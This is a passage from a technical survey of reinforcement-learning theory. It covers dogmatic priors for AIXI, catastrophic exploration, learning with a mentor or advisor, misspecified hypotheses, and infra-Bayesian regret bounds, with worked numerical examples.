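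Patience does not help here, because a failed test loses all future rewards, so the possible loss grows with the horizon as fast as the possible gain. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky lever, a failed test lost only one step's reward, so a patient enough agent ran the test.

If the risk of ruin is 1 per cent, refusing may well be right, and the agent forgoes at most about 0.009 per step. It can lose more if it overestimates the risk. If its routine is worth 0.5 and it assigns ruin a probability of 0.6, it will refuse an action that would in fact yield 1 forever. Its regret is then 0.5, and nothing it observes will correct the mistake.

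*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how to make AIXI obey almost any policy through such a fear. Take a policy π that a computer can carry out, such as always doing nothing, and a mixture ξ of the kind AIXI uses. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. Then combine the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

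The new mixture, which the paper calls a dogmatic prior, still gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, so it is a legitimate prior for AIXI. The weights of such a prior may add up to less than 1.

ν and ξ predict the same observations while the agent obeys π, so the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore obeys π for as long as ξ predicts that π will earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI remains 99 per cent sure that disobedience will earn nothing, and it keeps obeying any policy from which it expects more than 0.01.

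Suppose the task is to predict binary digits, with reward 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third digit right. AIXI with this prior gets a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half. In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any lever that gives some reward.

A forecaster loses little from the same change of prior. Since ξ′ is at least (ε/2)ξ, the mixture bound limits the extra loss to log₂(2/ε) bits, or 7.6 bits for ε = 0.01. AIXI still learns to predict the true value of the policy it follows, but it does not learn the value of actions it never takes. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, had already proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense, and extended the result to any fixed prior.

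One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. It succeeds at predicting digits because a threat to later rewards has no effect on it. Hutter also proved that Bayes-optimal policies learn in the class of ergodic decision processes when the effective horizon grows without limit.

Nobody has found an accepted test for which programming languages are natural, so there is no agreed basis for dismissing dogmatic priors as the result of an odd choice of language. A test could require a short translation from some reference language, but one would still have to justify the choice of reference.

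### Intelligence relative to a prior

These priors also affect a well-known definition of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its average value Σ w(μ) V(π, μ) over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. This score uses the Bayesian standard to measure intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure.

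*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that AIXI's intelligence score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if the prior used to score it differs from AIXI's own. One way is to give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a bad policy. Another is to keep AIXI's prior and change the scoring prior. For example, the scoring prior could give weight 0.99 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently would score at least 0.99. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some scoring prior.

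If only the first m steps count, at least one scale gives every policy the same score. Its programs begin with m bits that scramble the agent's actions, and averaging over all settings of these bits makes the observations independent of what the agent does.

Hutter had also shown in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy dominates it. This does not set AIXI apart, because Leike's proof about dominance shows that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments. The proof uses only environments with finitely many hidden states, so the result also holds for some much smaller classes of environments.

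In a learnable class, the influence of a fixed prior fades as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because Bayes-optimal policies learn every environment that has positive weight. If the class contains traps, the agent's first action, chosen using only the prior, may permanently limit how well it can do. Expected utility still ranks the policies, but someone with a different prior may have no reason to accept that ranking.

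### Curiosity and destruction

An agent can avoid permanent ignorance by continuing to explore, as posterior sampling does. Over time, posterior sampling becomes optimal from its current position in every environment in a countable class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that agents with such guarantees eventually run into any catastrophe they can still reach.

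They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities,

Best(μ | hₜ) − V(π, μ | hₜ) → 0 with probability 1.

Like sample complexity, this requirement compares the agent with the best continuation from its current situation, so an agent stuck at reward 0 forever satisfies it. Yet Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens to an agent that meets the requirement or becomes inaccessible to it. Such an agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction.

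The theorem assumes that in the true environment the agent's value does not approach 1, the value of receiving maximal rewards forever. An event counts as "accessible" if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and, from there, some computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose that in a recurring situation it takes some action 99 times and never again. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent takes that action a hundredth time, and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent observes the same things in both environments, so in the second it never makes the hundredth attempt and repeatedly passes up a value of 1, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to any number of attempts, and an induction extends it to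 plans of several steps.

The agent therefore carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often and survives each attempt with probability at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.001, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000.

A weaker guarantee, which requires the gap to vanish only on average over time, leads to almost the same result, except that the dangerous situation must recur in a positive share of all steps. Posterior sampling has this weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusion holds for it and the other known agents of this kind even if an agent could receive maximal rewards forever.

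The theorem does not specify when the catastrophe would happen. The alternative, that the catastrophe becomes inaccessible, may or may not mean that the agent is impaired. A chess program is not impaired by being unable to destroy itself, but Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it could no longer do so.

AIXI has neither guarantee and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of ½, while action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability ½ to action 1 never giving a reward and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, including ¼ on the first step.

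With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if action 1 fails at step 100, the probability that it will never give reward rises to at least 102/103. A further trial at any later step is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying action 1 and won't discover if it starts to give reward at step 150.

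### Assuming that mistakes are reversible

The proof that exploration is fatal requires the agent to succeed even in environments where the hundredth attempt at any action might lead to permanently high reward. Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning avoid this requirement by covering only environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, or that reset after each episode. In these environments, a mistake loses only a limited amount of reward, which becomes negligible over a long horizon.

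A class of environments may contain traps and still be learnable if the traps are the same in every environment. If button B is ruinous in all of them, the agent never presses it and can safely learn everything else. Learning can fail when an action that is necessary in one environment is ruinous in another.

Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that mistakes can be undone with the common assumption that noise follows a normal distribution. Algorithms that assume normal noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, but an algorithm that assumes mistakes can be undone may fail catastrophically when they can't. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret in this sense, for sufficiently general classes, eventually enter every trap they encounter. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or in surgery if the simulator leaves out something that matters.

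### A known safe action

Another remedy is to give the agent an action it knows is safe. In the two-button problem, suppose the agent may also walk away and receive 0.8 per step forever. Walking away lowers its worst-case regret from 0.5 to 0.2, but the agent then learns nothing about the buttons, so its regret never falls below 0.2. To learn as well as survive, the agent needs a way to tell which experiments are safe.

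In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) use similarity to familiar situations to judge when acting is safe. In each round, their agent observes an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy does well at the origin, which represents familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing on an input close to the origin cannot be catastrophic.

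Caution is provably necessary when the inputs have an infinite average distance from the origin. In that case, for some reward function, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms fail in this way because they start by trying every action.

Caution can't always keep regret low either. Suppose every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T from the origin, and committing is equally likely to always give a reward of 1 or always give a reward of 1 − LT. An agent that never commits has an expected regret of T/2, and an agent that commits at least once has an expected regret of at least (LT − 1)/2. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least 499.5, so its regret must be at least that high in one of the two cases. The prior again gives a lower bound on worst-case regret, whether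 or not anyone believes it.

For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that treats only inputs within distance ln T of the origin as safe to learn from. It divides this region into small cubes and commits in each until the data show that committing there does harm. Its regret is of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

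where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the price of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Both terms grow more slowly than T, but the logarithms matter in practice. Even with n = 1, and ignoring constants, the first term exceeds T until there are about 25 million rounds. Before then, the bound is no better than what an agent gets by always abstaining.

Liaw and Plaut also describe earlier work in which the agent has a safe fallback policy. Most of this work assumes that a single step can do only limited damage and that the fallback meets the safety requirement by a known margin. The agent can use this margin to explore, but its regret bound grows as the margin shrinks. Liaw and Plaut's own model makes neither assumption. Unlike a true trap, however, an error in their model is irreparable only for a given horizon, because any finite loss becomes small over a long enough run.

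### Asking an advisor

An advisor can reveal what the agent could not safely find out alone. Suppose the agent may let an advisor press one of the two buttons, and knows that the advisor never presses the ruinous one. The advisor then presses A in X and B in Y. An agent that delegates the first press has regret 0 in both environments, so delegating is optimal for a Bayesian with any prior. The assumption about the advisor changes the class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis now describes an environment together with an advisor, and the class excludes X paired with an advisor who presses B.

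Kosoy developed this idea into delegative reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent either acts directly or delegates the action to the advisor and watches. Each of the N hypotheses consists of a decision process with finitely many states and actions, together with a policy for the advisor. The reward for each state is known. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-term value and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The advisor may otherwise act at random and perform poorly.

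The algorithm is posterior sampling with an added safety check. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it; otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. When the sampled hypothesis is true, the advisor takes the recommended action with probability greater than ε. If the advisor does take it, the agent can immediately rule out every hypothesis under which the advisor never would. The agent therefore learns from delegating and needs to do it less over time. It also discards hypotheses whose probability has become very low, at a small risk of discarding the true one.

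Ignoring factors that depend on the problem, regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For an effective horizon of a million steps, regret is about 0.03 and the number of delegations is about 32. Kosoy first proves a Bayesian regret bound for a uniform prior on the N hypotheses, then multiplies it by N to get a bound for each environment. This is the same as dividing by the prior weight, 1/N, as in the equivalence theorem. With the best settings, the final bound grows as N^(3/2), so it is informative only if the effective horizon exceeds roughly N⁶ steps, which is a million steps for 10 hypotheses and a trillion for 100.

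Cohen and colleagues dropped the restriction to finitely many hypotheses. Their agent, Mentee, has a prior over all computable environments and a second prior over a countable set of policies that includes its mentor's. It defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from doing so, and otherwise maximises expected utility. They prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee's future value becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. They do not prove how quickly either happens, and Mentee may still enter a trap while it acts on its own beliefs.

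Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor and three agents that explore on their own, including posterior sampling. It deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

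### Help without a prior

Kosoy's agent and Mentee both rely on Bayesian beliefs about the environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace these beliefs with an assumption about similarity. In each round, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes this probability, but it can ask what the mentor would do. They assume that copying the mentor's answer from a similar situation changes this probability by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

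When a mistake cannot be undone, the aim is for total regret to tend to zero as the horizon T grows, because it is not enough for average regret to do so. For example, an extra 1/√T risk of a fatal mistake per round vanishes as T grows, but when T is 10,000 that risk is 1 per cent per round, and the agent's chance of surviving every round is about e^(−100).

Plaut and colleagues first show that similarity alone is not enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor of the mentor's actions. With such a class, both the total regret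 and the share of rounds in which the agent asks tend to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. It covers decision processes that never reset and may have infinitely many states and irreversible transitions. The agent predicts the mentor's action in each state. If the mentor has already taken that action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it too. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

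Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. An agent that falls into a trap is therefore compared with a mentor who stayed out of it. Plaut and colleagues show that this regret is at most T + 1 times the total regret in the catastrophe problem. Roughly, that total limits the probability that the agent ends up in worse states than the mentor, and the agent can lose at most T rewards by being in those states.

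When states are points in n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 534,000 for n = 10. In ten dimensions, the agent would ask a question in about half of all steps, because its questions have to cover the whole space. It must also measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem.

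The bound requires no prior and holds for every process that meets the assumptions, but it guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor. Kosoy's agent can approach optimal performance with a mediocre advisor, provided the advisor is safe in every state, including states that the agent's own plans have brought about. For example, a surgeon who gives safe advice in ordinary operations may not do so halfway through a procedure that only the agent understands.

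## What happens when the true environment is not among the hypotheses?

Most of the guarantees so far require the problem to be realizable, meaning that the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class H and a Bayesian's prior gives it positive weight. An agent that acts in the physical world cannot meet this condition exactly. If the true environment is outside H, neither the maximum that defines worst-case regret nor the average that defines Bayesian regret includes it, so a policy can score well on both standards and still do badly in the true environment.

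### Why the truth does not fit

An agent is part of the world it tries to predict. An exact model of that world would have to include the agent, its model and everything else, so running it would take more computation than the agent has. There is also a logical obstacle. If an agent could read its next action from its model, it could adopt the policy of doing the opposite, and the model would be wrong.

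Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this limit irreflexivity and applies it to agents that model each other. If Omega can model Bob perfectly, then Bob's model of Omega must be imperfect, because a perfect one would include a complete model of Bob himself.

A reader of Gelb's essay objected that an agent can learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group of points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But an agent that can choose the network can submit n points that are all connected to each other. The function will then return n in the first case and 1 in the second. Kosoy replied that such examples are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that a class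 could be practical to specify, feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe.

Leaving the true environment out of the hypotheses can be harmless. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin has a fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads the probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, this forecast converges to ½, which is the best forecast that any fixed-bias hypothesis can make.

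But suppose the outcomes come in blocks of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of every block of heads, the forecaster gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, and then a block of tails twice as long follows, so its forecasts never settle. The mixture bound still holds, so the forecaster does almost as well as the best coin in hindsight. But that coin loses about 0.92 bits per flip, while anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the sequence almost perfectly.

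### Failing outside the class

An agent that acts can do much worse. David Matolcsi gives an example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Action A always earns 1 and action B always earns 0. The agent also sees a stream of binary digits that its actions do not affect. H contains only bandits, so under every hypothesis the digits are independent random draws. One possible policy is to play B for as long as the digits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to play A forever after the pattern first breaks.

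In a bandit, the alternating pattern soon breaks. This policy plays B fewer than 2.2 times on average, whatever the probabilities of the digits, so at γ = 0.999 its regret is below 0.0022 in every environment in H. But if the digits always alternate, the policy plays B forever and has a regret of 1.

Random noise in the digits would not necessarily help, because a policy can have a similar flaw that still appears when the pattern occasionally breaks. Enlarging H only shifts the problem to other sequences. Suppose H contains every environment that has finitely many hidden states and lets the agent get from any state to any other. H then includes an environment that alternates, but a policy can have low regret throughout H and still fail on a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. This sequence follows a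 simple rule but is extremely unlikely under every environment in H.

A Bayes-optimal policy avoids this mistake if actions do not affect the digits under any hypothesis and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence positive probability. Replacing B with A then raises expected utility after any history, so the policy never plays B. The averaging standard therefore gives some protection that low regret alone does not.

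The protection disappears if the agent also considers hypotheses in which its actions affect what it sees. In another of Matolcsi's examples, playing B lowers the agent's utility, some observations are pleasant, and actions again don't actually affect observations. The observations spell out a promise in Morse code that a long run of pleasant observations will follow if the agent plays B until a certain step. The agent complies, but the pleasant observations don't follow, and a new message contains an apology and a bigger promise.

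Suppose playing B reduces reward by 0.25 per step, a pleasant observation is worth 1, and the prior gives each new message a 90 per cent chance of being true, however many earlier ones were false. A message at step t states that t steps of B will be followed by t steps of pleasant observations. Complying is worthwhile as long as 0.9γᵗ exceeds 0.25, which holds for about 1.3 effective horizons. The agent therefore plays B on steps that carry at least about 72 per cent of the discounted weight, however patient it is. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, since each message concerns a finite delay, and the class is learnable. The agent fails because the class does not include the true environment, where the messages keep turning out to be false.

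### Patterns in an unpredictable sequence

The prior in the Morse code example is contrived, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses might do better. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied a forecaster that uses such a prior, Solomonoff's universal prior. In their main example, every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. They prove that the forecasts for the even bits still converge to certainty when the odd bits follow no computable distribution, in which case no hypothesis describes the whole sequence. More generally, the forecaster learns any computable rule that determines infinitely many of the bits, whatever the other bits are.

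The proof takes each program that predicts a wrong bit where the rule applies and cuts off its output at the first mistake, which turns the program into a description of one finite string. The total weight of these descriptions becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs that have predicted the sequence correctly so far.

The theorem depends on rescaling the universal prior's probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1 at each step, which rarely matters elsewhere. Before rescaling, they add up to less than 1 because some programs halt or loop forever without producing another bit. The rescaled forecasts converge, but Lattimore and colleagues show that without rescaling, the probability of the correct even bit can fail to converge to 1.

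Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, studied how fast this learning happens. If a k-bit program describes the rule, the squared errors on the bits it determines have a finite sum. Their bound on this sum is of order k⁴ · 4ᵏ, which is exponential in the program's length. If a k-bit program computed the whole sequence, the sum of squared errors would be at most about 0.69k. When the rule determines only some of the bits, the unsquared errors on those bits can add up to infinity, though very slowly.

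For some choices of the odd bits, the sum is infinite, so the forecaster gives probability zero to the rule holding forever, even though it becomes ever more certain that the next even bit will follow the rule. Learning is easier when the rule is a classifier that labels each input within a fixed time limit. The bound on the squared errors is then polynomial in k.

These theorems cover only exact rules and forecasters that do not act. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the forecaster also learns a random rule, such as one that makes each even bit 0 with probability 0.9. Matolcsi is unsure whether an expected-utility maximiser with a similar prior would escape the false promises, because the hope of a large future reward might outweigh a long record of accurate forecasts.

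### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can specify a rule about some observations and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy (2025) describe this approach in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* for an agent that chooses an action a in each of T rounds, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a closed convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case where each set contains one distribution. The hypothesis "Lever 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7" instead assigns lever 1 a set containing every distribution in that range.

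In each round, the imaginary adversary Murphy picks any distribution from M(a) and may take the whole history into account. The hypothesis is true if the real environment always stays within these sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once. The value of an action under M is its lowest expected reward:

f_M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of the expected reward under μ.

The best reward per round that the agent can guarantee under M is the maximin value, max over a of f_M(a). Regret measures how far the agent falls short of it:

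R(π, M) = max over environments consistent with M of [T · max over a of f_M(a) − expected total reward of π].

An infra-Bayes-optimal policy minimises the average regret Σ w(M) R(π, M), where w is a prior over hypotheses. This standard is worst-case within each hypothesis and Bayesian across hypotheses. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, it is ordinary Bayesian regret, and if H has only one hypothesis, minimising it amounts to maximin. Matolcsi notes that the same proof establishes the equivalence theorem when these hypotheses replace environments.

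The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can now be a partial description of the world. The benchmark is also lower. If the environment is better for the agent than the worst one its hypothesis allows, the agent can have zero regret while earning much less than the best policy for that environment. Appel and Kosoy accept this because matching the best action in hindsight can be an unachievable standard. For some families of adversarial decision processes, regret against that standard grows exponentially with episode length.

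Gelb illustrates the benefit with a betting game. Two yes-or-no questions each have a 50 per cent chance of a yes. Omega asks one of them, and the other player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes his answer has no influence on the truth and expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega can predict his answers and, if he would get either question wrong, asks one that he would. Bob therefore wins only if he would get both right, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average.

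Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has one hypothesis that allows Omega to use any rule for choosing the question. Every bet has a negative expected payoff under at least one of these rules, so she declines. Bob could also protect himself by giving weight to the hypothesis that the choice of question depends on his answers, but he would first have to think of that hypothesis.

### How much does a partial hypothesis help?

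Matolcsi tested the new standard on the old examples and found that it does not rule out the flaw. Suppose the agent now loses 3 when the digit is 1 and loses 1 when it plays B, and each hypothesis restricts only the probabilities of single digits. The policy that plays B while the digits alternate still has low regret. Under the hypothesis that leaves the digits free, Murphy can cause a loss of 3 per step by always choosing 1. Alternating the digits to trick the agent into playing B would cause a loss of only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per step, so Murphy has no reason to do it.

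A richer class helps with the square-free sequence, even if it describes the sequence only partly. One useful hypothesis is that digits at positions divisible by 4 or 9 are 0 and all others are free. Under this hypothesis, Murphy can make two thirds of the digits 1, so an agent that always plays A loses 2 per step in the worst case. If a policy plays B throughout the square-free sequence, Murphy can produce that sequence, in which about 61 per cent of the digits are 1, and the policy's total loss is about 2.82 per step. Its regret is therefore at least 0.82 per step, so a policy with low regret under this hypothesis cannot play B throughout the sequence.

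Unexplained good luck can still undo such guarantees. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand and expects the worst from everything it cannot model. Several pleasant things then happen that none of its hypotheses explain. They are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would not have allowed them just to trick it into touching the stove. Every hypothesis now looks false, so a regret bound no longer restricts what the agent does, including whether it touches the stove.

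Matolcsi sees no satisfactory way to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from events the agent does not model. If the limit applies over a fixed number of steps, ever longer runs of bad and good luck can violate it. If it applies over the agent's whole discounted life, the hypothesis has to change with γ, and the definition of learnability no longer works.

Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm would pick a plausible hypothesis and follow its optimal policy, so it would touch the stove only if that were optimal under some plausible hypothesis. Kosoy looked for a stricter standard that would rule out the behaviour, such as convergence to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis, but two hypotheses can both be true and have no optimal policy in common. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch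 the stove to explore. Matolcsi considers the general guarantees weak so far but better than those of classical theory. The false promises in Morse code can also deceive an infra-Bayes-optimal agent with a suitably contrived prior.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Learnability does not specify how much experience an agent needs. For ordinary hypotheses, Dylan Foster and co-authors had shown that the decision-estimation coefficient nearly determines minimax regret. Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of the environment, p a distribution over actions, and D the Hellinger distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how far apart two distributions are. For a tolerance ε, one version of the coefficient is

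min over p of max over M of E[max f_M − f_M(a)],

where max f_M is the value of the best action under M, E averages over actions a drawn from p, and M ranges over the models in H with

E[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε².

The condition selects the models that the agent could hardly distinguish from its estimate while acting according to p. The agent can ignore models further away for now, because it would soon see the difference in the data. The coefficient is low if some p has low regret under every remaining model.

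Suppose two levers both seem to pay half the time, but either might pay with probability ½ + Δ, for some unknown Δ. If the agent picks a lever by tossing a fair coin, the average squared distance is about Δ²/4, so the condition allows only models with Δ up to 2ε. The regret per round is Δ/2, so it is at most ε. With ε around 1/√T, the total regret over T rounds is at most about √T, the usual rate for bandits.

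Appel and Kosoy adapt the coefficient to sets of distributions. They measure the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ by

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

This is zero when Ψ lies inside Φ, so a hypothesis is close to the estimate if it allows everything that the estimate predicts. They also soften the cut-off. The adversary spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses, so it can give weight ½ to a hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε². The "fuzzy" coefficient is

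dec_ε(H, M̄) = min over p of max over m of Σ m(M) E[max f_M − f_M̄(a)],

subject to Σ m(M) E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²,

where m(M) is the weight on M. The term f_M̄(a) is the reward that the agent's estimate predicts. Writing dec_ε(H) for the largest value over all estimates, they prove that an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions has, under every hypothesis in H,

regret ≤ 2T · dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

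Here β limits the total squared error of the estimates, α limits the total amount by which they overstate rewards, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. In each round, the algorithm discards hypotheses that differ too much from past estimates and then plays the p that minimises the coefficient.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, who bets against the market's forecast whenever it falls outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep total wealth constant whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the forecasts keep violating it, its bettor makes a steady profit. But the bettor can never hold more than the total wealth, so the sum of the errors must be limited. For N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ), which is 16.8 for a thousand hypotheses and δ = 0.0001.

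Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis states that a lever pays at least 0.7 on average, and the lever actually pays 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but would lead the agent to overestimate its reward. With the extra bettor, α grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to two problems. In robust linear bandits, each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space, and the point defines linear constraints on the probabilities of observations. Their regret bound is proportional to Z√T, ignoring logarithms and some geometric factors, while the earlier bound was proportional to Z²√T.

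The second problem is robust reinforcement learning, where Murphy influences each transition in episodes of h steps. With S states, A actions and at most one unit of expected reward per episode, the bound on regret over T episodes is of order h√(S³AT). The earlier bound grew faster, as T^(2/3), but the new one is lower only over long runs. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and both bounds on the same reward scale, this takes about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a billion episodes, the new bound is about 4 per cent of the maximum reward and the old one is about 7 per cent.

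Upper and lower bounds on regret do not yet match. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as √T, leaving aside the regret that estimation adds. The bounds are still close enough to identify the classes in which regret can grow as T raised to a power below 1, if good estimates are available.

The algorithm is also inefficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret in the reinforcement learning problem. One existing algorithm does so for the equivalent two-player games, but it has to see the opponent's moves. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies efficiency for bandits by comparing them with smoothed online learning, in which limits on the adversary make efficient learning possible, given a subroutine that finds the best hypothesis for past data. In smoothed online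 learning, the learner knows the set of distributions the adversary can choose from, whereas in a robust bandit it must learn the set. But the robust learner has an easier target, because it competes with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis instead of the best hypothesis in hindsight.

### The probability that AIXI leaves out

AIXI already has something like a set-valued belief. Like Solomonoff's forecaster, it uses hypotheses that may stop producing observations, so its probabilities for the next observation sum to less than one. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next. The belief then corresponds to the set of all distributions that assign the missing probability to some continuation,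 and they evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set.

If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. The new rule therefore gives AIXI's usual value function. In this sense, standard AIXI averages over its hypotheses and applies maximin to whatever they don't predict.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices if zero is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but ends the interaction with probability ½ each time. The rewards have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If the ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, so it is the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter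 point out that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In their main experiment, two levers pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else can happen. In a risky world, the better lever sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. (The reported regrets fit a 1 per cent chance of this per pull and runs of 100 pulls.)

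All agents have the same ordinary prior over which lever is better. The Bayesians also assign a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian assigns no such probability and chooses the lever with the highest expected reward in the worse of the two kinds of world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
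| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 on risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 on risky | **0.65** | **609.6** |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 on risky | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | **39.6** |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian does as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 99 times the Bayesian's and equals the loss from pulling the worse lever in 99 rounds out of 100.

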